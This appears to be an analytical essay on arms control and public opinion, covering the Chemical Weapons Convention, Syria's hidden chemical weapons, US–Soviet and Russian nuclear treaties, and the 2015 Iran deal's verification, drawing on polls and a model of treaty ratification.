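The Bush administration signed the Convention in January 1993, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. The Senate was due to vote in September 1996, but the treaty's supporters postponed the vote after Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, came out against it.

Critics mainly argued that nobody could verify compliance with the treaty. A government can make nerve agent in a small building or in a corner of an ordinary chemical plant, so satellites are of little help. James Woolsey, Clinton's first director of Central Intelligence, had told senators in 1994 that he could not be highly confident of detecting violations, especially small ones. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief against the treaty, criticized American negotiators for dropping their demand for "any time, anywhere" inspections. Critics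 also pointed out that some of the most likely cheats, including Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria, had not signed.

Supporters conceded that verification would be imperfect. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in prepared testimony that no treaty is 100 percent verifiable but that this one was effectively so. The Congressional Record (1996) includes a letter from former President Bush making the same case. In arms control, "effectively verifiable" usually means that a country would learn of any cheating large enough to threaten it in time to respond. The two sides therefore disagreed less about whether a cheat could hide a few tonnes than about whether that amount mattered. It probably posed little threat to American forces, who had masks, protective suits and nuclear weapons behind them, but a much greater one to people in Syrian towns, who had none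 of these.

During the final debate, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan presented challenge inspections as one of the treaty's advantages, according to the Congressional Record. Senators on both sides argued about how strong these inspections were, but no government went on to use them.

In February 1997 Senator Richard Lugar, a leading Republican supporter, released a poll in which 84 percent of Americans wanted the Senate to ratify the treaty and 13 percent did not. *Public strongly favors CWC*, a release in the online archive of the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the question, which described a treaty that would "ban the production, possession, transfer, and use of poison gas worldwide". The question mentioned neither costs nor cheating, so it gave respondents little reason to say no.

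According to FAS, two firms, one with Republican ties and one with Democratic ties, ran the poll for the Henry L. Stimson Center, a non-partisan research group. But the centre was not neutral about the treaty. Parachini (1997), who described the ratification fight in *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC*, was a senior associate there and had also chaired the Poison Gas Task Force, a coalition of more than 20 organisations that coordinated public education on the treaty. In the same poll, 63 percent said that the treaty was a better way to protect the country than keeping American chemical weapons. That choice was somewhat hypothetical, because the United States had already decided to destroy its stockpile.

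Another poll question from the debate was whether people would support the treaty "if countries that violated its prohibitions went unpunished". In a rebuttal that FAS also archived, the treaty's defenders answered "Well no" and added that the United States could not help enforce the rules if it stayed outside. In terms of the worked example, respondents to the Stimson Center's poll could assume that cheats would face a response (a high e), while this question ruled that out (e = 0). Neither question shows what people already thought about punishment.

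Moore (1997), in *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argued just before the vote that constituents were indifferent to the treaty and that senators who opposed it would face no penalty. Moore worked for the Heritage Foundation and was trying to make it easier for senators to vote no. But the claim of indifference fits the public's inattention to the test ban vote two years later. It is also compatible with the 84 percent figure, since people can favour a treaty when asked and never think about it again.

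The Senate approved the Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted for it, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51*. It would have failed if eight of the 74 supporters had voted no. Dole had changed sides to support it the day before, and Trent Lott, the Republican leader, announced on the day of the vote that he would vote yes.

Those votes depended on 28 conditions that supporters and opponents had negotiated over several months. The conditions are binding on the president (U.S. Senate, 1997). Some deal with cheating by other countries. The president must report to Congress every year on whether other members are complying, and must consult the Senate if one of them commits a serious violation. Other conditions protect Americans from the inspectors. Chemical samples that inspectors collect in the United States may not go to foreign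 laboratories, and the government needs a search warrant for a challenge inspection if the site's owner refuses entry.

Senators also removed five "killer" conditions that would have stopped the president from completing ratification, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. One would have required him to certify first that the treaty was effectively verifiable. Clinton accepted the other 28 conditions the next day and said that they covered "virtually every issue of interest and concern" (*Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997).

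A year later Congress went further and allowed the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds. If other countries copied these protections, inspections would be weaker everywhere, even though the critics' complaint was that inspections were too weak.

Polls on the Convention looked much like polls on the test ban that the Senate defeated in 1999, so public support does not explain why only one of the treaties passed. The Convention probably passed because of the bargaining over particular doubts, and because a Republican president had negotiated it and the Republican leader voted for it.

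### September 2013: approving of a deal and expecting it to fail

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburban area near Damascus. President Obama threatened air strikes against Bashar al-Assad's government. To avert them, and under pressure from Russia and the United States, Syria agreed to join the OPCW and hand over its chemical weapons, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

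*Public Backs Diplomatic Approach in Syria, But Distrusts Syria and Russia* (2013) reports a Pew Research Center poll of 1,002 Americans, conducted from 12 to 15 September while American and Russian diplomats were settling the terms. Obama's decision to delay the strikes and pursue diplomacy had the approval of 67 percent, while 23 percent disapproved. But 57 percent thought Syria would not give up control of its chemical weapons, and 26 percent thought it would. At least 24 percent must therefore have approved of the diplomatic route while expecting it to fail. Only 8 percent thought the United States could trust Syria at least a fair amount, and 24 percent said the same of Russia, which was supposed to help make Syria comply.

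This combination looks less odd given that the alternative to an agreement in September 2013 was air strikes, which most Americans did not want. Opposition rose from 48 to 63 percent in the week before Obama was due to make the case for the strikes, according to PBS NewsHour's *Latest survey finds growing public opposition to airstrikes against Syria* (2013). Someone who expected Syria to cheat could still prefer an agreement to air strikes. Pew's question also combined the delay with the diplomacy, so some of the 67 percent may have approved only of the delay.

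Americans also leaned against using force to uphold the deal. Daily Alert's *U.S. Poll*, a digest of the same survey, reports that 37 percent favoured air strikes if Syria kept its weapons and 49 percent opposed them. Iklé had asked what happens after a violation is detected, and the poll showed weak public support for a military response.

Threats of punishment are popular partly because people don't have to imagine carrying them out, and Americans were much more willing to support military action against Syria when a chemical attack was hypothetical. PBS's *Americans wary of Syria intervention* reports that in a Washington Post/ABC News poll from December 2012, 63 percent were in favour of intervening militarily if Assad's government attacked Syrians with chemical weapons. Nine months later the government had done so, and a Marist poll found that 32 percent favoured limited air strikes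 and 58 percent opposed them. The two questions were worded differently, but the second proposed a smaller military action, which should have been easier to support.

Marist repeated its question in April 2017, after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and found 56 percent in favour and 35 percent against, according to PollingReport. By then President Trump had fired missiles at a Syrian air base without serious consequences for the United States. Many Republicans may have followed their party now that a Republican president was ordering the strikes. Americans may also have lost patience with Assad after four years of broken promises. We can't tell from the poll how much each of these factors mattered.

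### What Syria gave up and what it kept

The 2013 deal did remove many weapons. In 2014 ships carried about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals out of Syria, and an American vessel neutralised some of the most dangerous at sea. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals that left the country and all 27 declared production plants have been destroyed.

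But almost from the start, the inspectors doubted that the declaration was complete. Since 2014 they have listed 26 problems with it, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared. By May 2026 they had resolved seven of them.

Gas attacks continued as well. The OPCW could investigate them without a challenge inspection, because its head can set up a fact-finding mission when there are serious allegations of use (International Peace Institute, 2017). In Syria, this mission established whether an attack had taken place, and a joint investigation with the United Nations named those responsible. The joint investigation blamed the Syrian government for the attack on Khan Shaykhun, and Russia vetoed its renewal within weeks. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to give the organisation its own team for identifying attackers.

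In 2020 that team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out three attacks in late March 2017. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites behind the attacks, and to resolve the problems with its declaration, but Syria did none of these things.

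In April 2021 the OPCW's member states suspended Syria's voting rights and several other privileges until it complied, a punishment the organisation had never used before. The suspension evidently had little effect on Assad. Later that year his government was still refusing a visa to one of the inspectors, and the OPCW would not send its team without that person, Daily Sabah reported. The United States carried out brief military strikes in April 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in April 2018 after the attack on Douma, but did not try to make Syria open its stores.

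### After Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government under Ahmed al-Sharaa let OPCW inspectors in, after what the organisation's head called "11 years of obstruction by the former regime" (OPCW, *Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2025). Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme.

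The inspectors' work was slow even with access. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations since their return in March 2025, and buried barrels at one of them contained chemical warfare agents. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared before anyone could account for them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The inspectors left the country in March 2026 because of the security situation and came back about a month later.

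In May they reached several undeclared sites near the coast and in central Syria, where they found dozens of bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta in 2013, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta* (2026).

The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026), an Associated Press story, presents this as a reward for cooperation. As late as May, Syria had completed none of the steps that members set in 2021 as the condition for restoring its rights. In November 2025, members had changed the rule to let the Executive Council consider progress, and said this would set no precedent. Restoring the rights was reasonable because a different government was trying to clear up Assad's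 crimes, but the suspension never produced the compliance it was meant to.

In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the newly found bombs. Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reported for the Syrian state news agency that this was the organisation's first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. In early November inspectors identified more equipment that they think the old programme used.

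### Whether Syria proved the cynics right

In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, which documents abuses in the war, calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. He counts more than 70 rockets and bombs in the May discovery, along with ingredients for sarin. On his account, the 57 percent in Pew's poll were right. Syria joined a treaty with some of the strongest inspection rules in arms control, broke it repeatedly, and was punished only mildly or briefly. Without the rebels' victory over Assad, the inspectors might still lack visas and would not have found the hidden bombs.

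The opposite reading is that the inspection system removed most of the arsenal and exposed the rest. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said in May 2026 that the old regime had "unsuccessfully attempted to mislead" the inspectors, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. The record supports him, since the OPCW had refused for more than a decade to certify Syria's declaration as complete. But although the inspectors knew Syria was hiding something, they did not know where it was or have a way to get at it.

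A rough calculation supports the claim about most of the arsenal. If each of the 42 bombs could carry a third of a tonne of agent, which is probably an overestimate, together they could have held about 14 tonnes, or about one percent of what left the country in 2014. The total will grow because inspectors have yet to visit most of the 100 or so suspect locations. France's delegate told the Security Council in June that the find was only beginning to reveal how much Assad had hidden.

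Removing the declared stockpile was worth doing even if Assad cheated on the rest. The alternative was to leave 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in a country where the government was using gas and where armed groups, including Islamic State, were overrunning army bases. Some of the chemicals would probably have killed people. But the cynics are right about Assad, and their best evidence is the failure of enforcement. The OPCW established who was using gas, published the finding and gave Syria a deadline, and then nobody was willing to do enough to change Assad's behaviour.

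The new evidence has not convinced everyone either. Britain's delegate called the weapons further proof that Assad had tried to deceive the world. Russia's delegate objected that the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame too quickly, and said that the organisation had "long ago compromised itself". Russia had protected Assad throughout the war, so its objection is not surprising, but it shows that even finding bombs in a bunker won't persuade those who reject the inspectors.

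### Support for the ban itself

None of the polls described here measured whether Syria's violations weakened public support for banning chemical weapons. The 1997 polls came before them, and the questions from 2012, 2013 and 2017 were about diplomacy and military action. A person who opposed bombing Syria could still have firmly supported the Convention. Support for air strikes had risen by 2017, perhaps because repeated violations made Americans keener to defend the ban, but the change of president is at least as good an explanation. A direct test would require asking the same question about the Convention before and after the attacks, or running a survey experiment.

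No government has left the Convention, over Syria or for any other reason. In 2021 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights, with 34 abstentions.

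## US and Soviet or Russian nuclear limits: from SALT II to the end of New START

From 1972 until February 2026, Washington and Moscow almost always had some agreed limit on their long-range nuclear weapons. Most Americans liked the limits but expected Moscow to cheat. They were suspicious in 1979, when SALT II ran into trouble in the Senate, and still were in 1987, a few months before the Senate approved the next major treaty by 93 votes to 5. Public distrust alone can't explain why one treaty failed and the other passed. Who the president was and what he offered in return for the Senate's consent seem to have mattered more.

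### SALT II: the more people heard, the less they liked it

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979. It would have limited each country to 2,250 long-range missiles and bombers until 1985. In January 1979, with the negotiations nearly over, a Harris poll in Graham's collection read people a list of statements about the coming agreement. Some 85 percent agreed that it was vital for the two countries to limit nuclear arms. But 58 percent also agreed that any inspection system would be worthless because the Russians would find a way to cheat, while 34 percent disagreed. At least 43 percent must have agreed with both statements. The 85 and 58 percent figures are probably a little high, since some people agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. SALT II did not provide for inspectors, so most respondents were dismissing a stronger safeguard than the treaty contained.

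Few people knew much about the treaty at this stage. In March, NBC and the Associated Press asked whether people had heard enough about SALT II to have an opinion. 79 percent had not, 13 percent favoured it and 6 percent opposed it. By October, the share who had not heard enough had fallen to 44 percent, with 25 percent in favour and 26 percent against. Between the first two of the five polls in this series, support doubled to 26 percent and opposition rose by one point. After that, the group without an opinion shrank by 20 points, opposition grew by 19 and support slipped by one.

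Gallup asked only people who had heard of SALT II whether the Senate should ratify it. In March 1979 they favored ratification by 51 to 18 percent, but in October they were split, 34 to 35 percent. Gallup also asked them what the treaty's advantages would be. Over the same months, the share of the public answering that it had none, at least for the United States, rose from 12 to 23 percent. This category included people who said Russia doesn't keep its word, so the figure can't separate distrust of Moscow from dislike of the terms.

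In those months, Senate hearings gave the treaty's critics a platform, and news broke in August that a Soviet brigade was stationed in Cuba. The best-known opposition group, the Committee on the Present Danger, tied SALT II to a broader case for more military spending. Graham doubts that such groups changed many minds, because opinion on defence was already moving toward their position before they organised, and estimates their effect at ten points at most.

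Carter's officials explained SALT II in technical detail that few people took in. On average, 6 percent of the public could name an advantage of the treaty that was even close to its purpose. The officials' speeches mentioned only at the end that the Soviet Union would have to destroy several hundred missiles and the United States none. Graham thinks this would have been the best answer to people who suspected that Moscow had outwitted the American negotiators.

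Carter gave up on ratifying SALT II after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December 1979. The invasion also changed senators' minds, but it did not lower support among people who knew of the treaty. In March 1980 they favoured ratifying it by 39 to 36 percent, slightly better than in October. Public support had already fallen before the invasion.

### What inspectors could see that satellites could not

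SALT II relied on national technical means, such as satellites, for verification. Satellites can photograph missile silos, bombers on runways and submarines in port, but they can't show how many warheads a missile carries. During the SALT I talks, the Joint Chiefs of Staff would accept a ban on multiple warheads only with on-site inspection, which Moscow refused. In early 1979, the United States lost its listening posts in Iran, which had tracked Soviet missile tests, because of the Iranian revolution. The loss came while Washington was telling the public that it could catch the Soviets cheating.

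The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 310 and 3,420 miles. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit, because one banned missile is enough to prove a violation. But the main Soviet missile of this type, the SS-20, travelled on trucks and could sit in a garage, out of sight of satellites.

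The two sides therefore exchanged lists of their missiles and where they were kept. Inspectors visited those sites to check the lists, watched the missiles being destroyed, and could return at short notice to make sure none had been brought back. They also kept a permanent watch outside one factory in each country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, and both left the plant in closed canisters. A satellite could only count the canisters, but inspectors at the gate could measure and X-ray their contents.

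The inspectors could search only the places on the lists. Satellites and spies still had to find any missile hidden elsewhere, much as routine chemical inspections could not find the hidden weapons in Syria. Inspection made cheating at the known sites very hard, so a country that wanted to cheat was more likely to build a separate secret supply, which would be expensive and easier to notice.

Reagan quoted the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" so often that Gorbachev teased him about it at the signing. The phrase helped Reagan at home with conservatives who feared he had gone soft on Moscow. It shifted the argument from whether the Soviet Union would keep its word to whether the United States would find out if it didn't, and Reagan could answer that second question by pointing to inspectors at a Soviet factory gate. In the terms of the worked example, he was promising a higher d to people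 whose p was low. The word "trust" could also appeal to supporters of better relations.

### Did inspections make anyone trust Moscow?

Polls before the treaty suggest that Reagan's argument addressed the weaker of two common doubts. In an April 1983 Roper poll on arguments against a nuclear weapons freeze, 66 percent were at least somewhat convinced by the argument that the Soviet Union could not be trusted to keep one, and no other argument convinced more people. The argument that neither side would know whether the other was complying convinced 53 percent. In a November 1985 ABC/Washington Post poll, 75 percent thought the Soviet Union would try to cheat on a nuclear agreement, and 17 percent thought it would not.

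In October 1987, two months before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, another poll asked people whether they agreed that the United States should sign no agreements limiting nuclear arms because the Soviets would not keep them. Half agreed and 45 percent disagreed. Respondents were again reacting to a statement read aloud, but the result suggests that the treaty's success did not depend on widespread trust in Soviet promises.

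By July 1988 attitudes had softened. In a poll that month, 44 percent said that the United States could trust the Soviet Union more than it could ten years earlier, and 6 percent said less. Among those who said more, 28 percent cited Gorbachev as a reason, 26 percent cited better communication through summits, and 26 percent cited greater Soviet openness. Only 8 percent mentioned an arms control treaty, and inspections were not among the main answers. Asked what the Soviets could do to earn more trust, respondents most often said that they should keep their word and be more open.

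These answers don't rule out an effect from inspections, since the first INF inspectors had only just started work. But no poll from these years shows that inspections led more people to believe the Soviet Union was complying. To test this, a pollster would have had to ask about compliance before and after people learned of the inspections, or tell only half the sample about them.

Later surveys measured support for treaties. In early 2019 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation told people that New START gave each side 18 on-site inspections a year, then read them arguments for and against extending the treaty. Voice of the People's *Nuclear Weapons* reports that 82 percent favoured extending it. Every respondent got the same briefing, so the result can't show how much mentioning inspections affected support, and the survey didn't ask whether Russia would comply. Also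 in early 2019, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation, found that 87 percent of Americans wanted an agreement with Russia to limit nuclear weapons, as did 74 percent of Russians in a parallel poll. The Council's question, as Wojtowicz and Smeltz describe it in *Americans and Russians Agree*, did not mention inspections. The two surveys' questions differ too much for a close comparison, but with American support already at 87 percent, mentioning inspections could not have raised it much.

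The INF Treaty also provided a rare test of what people want when their own government accuses the other side of cheating. Its inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. In February 2019 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw. The Maryland survey, which finished the day before the announcement, described both sides' accusations to respondents. Two thirds of them, and 55 percent of Republicans, wanted to stay in the treaty and keep working on the problem with Russia. Three weeks later, the Chicago Council found that 54 percent opposed withdrawal and 41 percent supported it, with a sharp party split.

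Wojtowicz and Smeltz suggest that Republicans instinctively support the president's decision but find the case for staying more convincing once they hear it. They may be right, but Trump's announcement came between the surveys, and Republicans may simply have followed it. The Maryland question also included talks with Russia as part of staying in. Either way, an American accusation of cheating did not by itself turn a majority against the treaty.

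### Why a hawk might find it easier

According to a well-known theory, leaders with a reputation for toughness can make peace more easily than leaders known for wanting it. Goldfien's *To Agree or Not to Agree* explains the usual reasoning. Presidents know more than voters about a rival's intentions. When a dove (a leader who favours cooperation) proposes a treaty, voters can't tell whether the rival has become safer to deal with or the president would have wanted a treaty anyway. A hawk dislikes compromise, so a hawk's decision to sign is evidence that the treaty is sound. Goldfien reports that several studies have found that cooperative policies get more support at home when hawks carry them out.

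If so, only hawkish presidents should be able to get treaties ratified. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue in *The Ratification Premium* that dovish presidents can too, but have to concede more. They use a mathematical model of a president, a senator whose vote decides the outcome, and a senator who specialises in defence. The president and the specialist know whether the rival will comply, but the deciding senator does not.

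In the model, each politician values a level of military spending by the formula

U = (1 − m) + g × m/(m + f)

where m is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military and f is the rival's share. The first part is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of international influence, multiplied by g, which measures how much the politician cares about that influence. Hawks have a high g.

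The following numbers are invented. Suppose each country spends 0.2, and a treaty would have each cut to 0.1. A dovish president has g = 0.45, and a hawkish senator has g = 1.25.

| | Rival also cuts | Rival cheats and stays at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | gains 0.10 | gains 0.025 |
| Hawkish senator | gains 0.10 | loses 0.11 |

The dovish president gains even if the rival cheats, because the cut frees money for things the president values more. The senator therefore can't learn anything about the rival from the president's signature, and is better off voting yes only if the chance of compliance is above about 52 percent. A hawkish president with the senator's preferences would lose from a treaty that the rival broke, so would sign only if the rival was going to comply.

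A dove can get around this with the help of the defence specialist. Suppose the specialist has the same g as the senator but belongs to the opposition party and gains 0.15 from seeing the president fail. If the rival will comply, the president can win this specialist's endorsement with a concession worth 0.05. If the rival will cheat, the concession must be worth about 0.26. Other senators can see the size of the concession, so they can infer from a small one that the treaty is safe, even though they know the president made it to win the endorsement. Kreps and colleagues call the extra concessions that doves must make a ratification premium. These usually take the form of more defence spending on things the treaty doesn't limit.

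### What four presidents paid

To test this, Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties. Each pair has one treaty by a Republican president and one by a Democrat from the same era.

| Treaty | President | Main concessions at home | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Nixon, Republican | Submarine and bomber programmes he already wanted | 88–2 |
| SALT II (1979) | Carter, Democrat | About 4 percent more for defence | None held |
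| SORT (2002) | George W. Bush, Republican | Almost none | 95–0 |
| New START (2010) | Obama, Democrat | $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernisation | 71–26 |

Carter's best hope for getting SALT II ratified was Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat whom other senators trusted on military matters. Senator Lawton Chiles explained why senators needed someone to follow: "SALT is incredibly complicated. It hurts your head." Nunn had some worries about verification but mainly wanted a bigger defence budget. In August 1979 he and two colleagues asked for annual growth of 4 to 5 percent, when Carter had proposed 3. Carter resisted through the autumn, then announced roughly 4 percent on 12 December, two weeks before Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.

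Obama offered $80 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal when he sent New START to the Senate in May 2010, and raised the offer in November. The administration spent months trying to win over Jon Kyl, the Republican who had organised the defeat of the test ban treaty in 1999, but Kyl opposed New START. Obama kept the spending offer and, with help from Republican former secretaries of state, won the support of another Republican, Bob Corker.

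SORT and New START offer the most useful comparison for judging how much verification matters in the Senate. SORT, the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads. It had no inspections of its own and relied on those of an older treaty, START I, which were due to end in 2009. John Kerry, then a Democratic senator, called it "as flimsy a treaty" as the Senate had ever considered, but his amendment to strengthen verification failed by 50 votes to 45. New START had a slightly lower limit, 1,550, and a new inspection system. The Senate approved SORT unanimously, while 26 senators voted against New START even though its checks were stronger.

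But the pairs differ in other ways. Relations with Moscow were fairly good in 1972 and 2002. They were worse in 1979, and by 2010 Russia had invaded Georgia, so senators had better reasons to doubt compliance under the two Democrats. The parties had also grown further apart by 2010. The model treats partisanship and hawkishness as interchangeable, which makes it hard to say whether Obama had more trouble winning ratification because he was a dove or because he was a Democrat. Nunn doesn't fit the model well either, since his voting record was slightly less hawkish than the deciding senator's and the model requires a specialist who is more hawkish.

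Other votes support at least the part of the theory about hawks. While Bill Clinton was president, the Senate approved START II, which his Republican predecessor had negotiated, by 87 to 4. Seven percent of the Republicans who voted on Clinton's own test ban treaty supported it.

Graham disagrees with Kreps and colleagues about whether SALT II could have passed. Graham thinks ratification was doomed before the campaign for it began, because the administration had ignored public opinion. Kreps and colleagues think Carter came close, and cite a historian of the treaty who concluded that it would have passed in mid or late August. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved it 9 to 6 in November, after it had lost public support. So public opinion probably hadn't doomed the treaty, although it gave Nunn no reason to reduce his demands.

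Kreps and colleagues leave voters out of their model, arguing that most pay little attention. For New START, they cite a Pew survey from December 2010, shortly before the Senate vote. A majority supported the treaty, but 52 percent had heard only a little about it and 31 percent had heard nothing. These figures don't measure how many people expected Russia to cheat.

If doubt about the other side's compliance forces a president to fund new weapons programmes to win approval for a treaty, the result is less disarmament even when the treaty passes. Voters may never notice, because the treaty makes headlines while the spending is in the defence budget.

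### When the other side makes the offer

A peace offer also has to convince the country that receives it, and a leader's hawkish reputation may make that harder. Two survey experiments in spring 2021 described an imaginary Russian leader in 2027 to more than 4,500 American adults. The leader closed some of Russia's military bases in the Arctic and said he hoped to find common ground with the United States. Half the respondents, chosen at random, were told that he had a reputation for preferring military solutions, and the rest that he had a reputation for preferring diplomacy. The researchers then asked whether the United States should close some of its own Arctic bases.

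In the first experiment, the United States started with nine bases and Russia with seven. When the Russian leader closed one base, 30 percent of respondents wanted to reciprocate if the leader had a reputation as a hawk, and about 46 percent if the leader had a reputation as a dove. In the second experiment, Russia started with nine bases and the United States with seven, and the leader's reputation made almost no difference. About 17 percent wanted to reciprocate with a hawk and fewer than 20 percent with a dove.

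Yet in both experiments the dove's reputation raised the share who believed he wanted peace by 31 points. In the second experiment, people were hardly any more willing to cut despite being far more trusting, apparently because Russia would still have had the stronger position even if its leader was sincere. When the leader instead closed seven of Russia's nine bases, leaving the United States well ahead, average support for reciprocating rose from 18 to 44 percent. Americans who feared being the weaker side responded much more to a change in the balance of forces than to the other leader's character.

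The case is hypothetical and concerns a choice about bases, with no treaty or inspections. It does show that belief in the other side's good faith and support for cooperating with it can change independently, which is rarely visible in ordinary polls.

Goldfien tries to reconcile the two sides of the theory by arguing that leaders who face elections need a hawk's credibility at home, while leaders who don't are free to be doves, which makes them more attractive partners abroad. Reagan and Gorbachev fit this description, as do Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt, who made peace in the late 1970s. On this account, Gorbachev's eagerness for a deal did at least as much to end the Cold War as Reagan's reputation. Two pairs of leaders are weak evidence for a general rule, but the point about Gorbachev fits the 1988 poll, in which Americans who had become more trusting most often gave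 him as the reason.

### The Prague survey and the fear of cheating

Smetana and colleagues at the Peace Research Center Prague ran their survey in autumn 2023, after Russia had suspended its participation in New START. Most respondents learned what the treaty did from the survey itself, and almost all of them then called it important. In every political group, 84 to 88 percent supported talks with Russia on a replacement. Overall, 88 percent supported negotiating a nuclear treaty with China, with support at 93 percent among Democrats and about 85 percent among Republicans and independents. Almost a third of respondents strongly agreed with talks with Russia, and 38 percent strongly agreed with talks with China.

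When Smetana and colleagues asked for the most compelling reason against talks, opponents most often cited cheating, including 39 percent of those opposed to talks with China and 29 percent of those opposed to talks with Russia. Few respondents opposed talks, so these shares amount to fewer than 50 people each, or about 5 percent of the whole sample for China and 4 percent for Russia. With groups this small, chance could account for most of the ten-point gap, so the survey is poor evidence that Americans expect more cheating from China than from Russia.

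Opponents also gave other reasons. Twenty-two percent said Russia did not deserve talks because of its behaviour towards Ukraine or NATO, and 22 percent said the same of China because of its behaviour towards Taiwan. Another 19 percent in Russia's case and 13 percent in China's doubted that the Biden administration could negotiate good terms. About a tenth wanted no limits on the American arsenal.

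Smetana and colleagues conclude that worries about non-compliance are "particularly pronounced among Americans" and that politicians could easily exploit them. Their survey doesn't establish the first claim, because it collected reasons against talks only from people who opposed them. It would have missed the worries of people who supported talks but thought Russia would probably cheat, as many supporters in the 1979 Harris poll thought the Soviet Union would.

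The warning may still be right, and older polls are better evidence for it. Three quarters of Americans expected Soviet cheating in 1985, and opposition to SALT II grew as people heard more about it. A campaign against a new treaty would be easier if most of today's supporters also expect cheating, because it wouldn't first have to convince them. Researchers could test this by asking survey respondents whether they expect cheating, then showing a politician's attack on the treaty to a random half and comparing support between the two groups.

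The same experiment could test the proposal by Smetana and colleagues that advocates emphasize effective verification. This would suit people who worry that cheating would go unnoticed, but may do less for those who, like the 58 percent in 1979, think inspections are worthless because the Russians will find a way round them.

### The end of the caps

New START allowed one extension of up to five years, and the two governments used it in 2021. The pandemic had halted on-site inspections in March 2020, and Russia's suspension of the treaty in 2023 ended any prospect of resuming them. The limits stayed in place until the treaty expired in February 2026.

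The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American group that campaigns to reduce nuclear dangers, had commissioned a YouGov poll with another advocacy organisation, ReThink Media. NTI's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?* reports that 91 percent of Americans supported capping the two arsenals, including 89 percent of Trump voters. NTI wanted a result like this, and the figure doesn't show what people would give up for the caps or whether they thought Russia would respect them. But the Chicago Council and the Prague researchers got similar results with their own questions, so there is little reason to doubt that a large majority wanted limits.

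Under Graham's scale, support above 80 percent should overcome opposition. It did not do so in the 1999 test ban vote or when New START expired, probably for similar reasons. NTI found that few people knew the treaty was expiring. Before the deadline, NTI had put up posters around Washington quoting Trump in favour of nuclear restraint, including his remark that "we have to stop nuclear weapons".

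Because New START had an expiry date, its limits could also end without anyone acting. When a president asks the Senate to approve a treaty, opponents need 34 senators to vote no in public. In 2026 nobody had to vote against the caps or argue that Russia would cheat. The limits ended because the two governments did not agree on a replacement, and there was no vote for the 91 percent to follow.

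## The 2015 Iran nuclear deal and doubt about Iran's compliance

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. Most Americans expected Iran to cheat. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, then repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, but the United States left the deal in May 2018. In a poll taken that month, 62 percent of Americans said that Iran had broken it.

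### How the deal would catch a cheat

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges, fast-spinning machines, raise that share. Power stations need about 5 percent and a bomb usually needs about 90, and the same machines can produce both. According to CISSM's *Assessing the Iran Deal* (2015), a University of Maryland report on a survey of voters, the deal kept Iran's enrichment below 3.67 percent for 15 years, cut its stock of enriched uranium by 98 percent and put two thirds of its centrifuges into storage. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

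If Iran had tried to cheat at Natanz, its main enrichment plant, inspectors would probably have noticed within days, because instruments there measured the enrichment level continuously and inspectors could visit every day. That would have left governments most of a year to respond.

A secret plant would be harder to find, but it would need uranium and centrifuges. Inspectors therefore tracked uranium from the mines onward and watched the workshops that made centrifuge parts. To supply a secret plant, Iran would have had to take uranium and centrifuge parts from supplies that inspectors were monitoring.

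Inspectors could also ask to enter any other site they suspected, including a military base. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to settle such a request. If they could not agree, a commission of Iran, the six powers and the European Union had seven days to decide by majority vote, and Iran then had three days to comply. Iran, Russia and China together could not block the other five members. Traces of uranium are very hard to remove in 24 days, but some weapons work, such as testing conventional explosives, involves no uranium and would be easier to hide.

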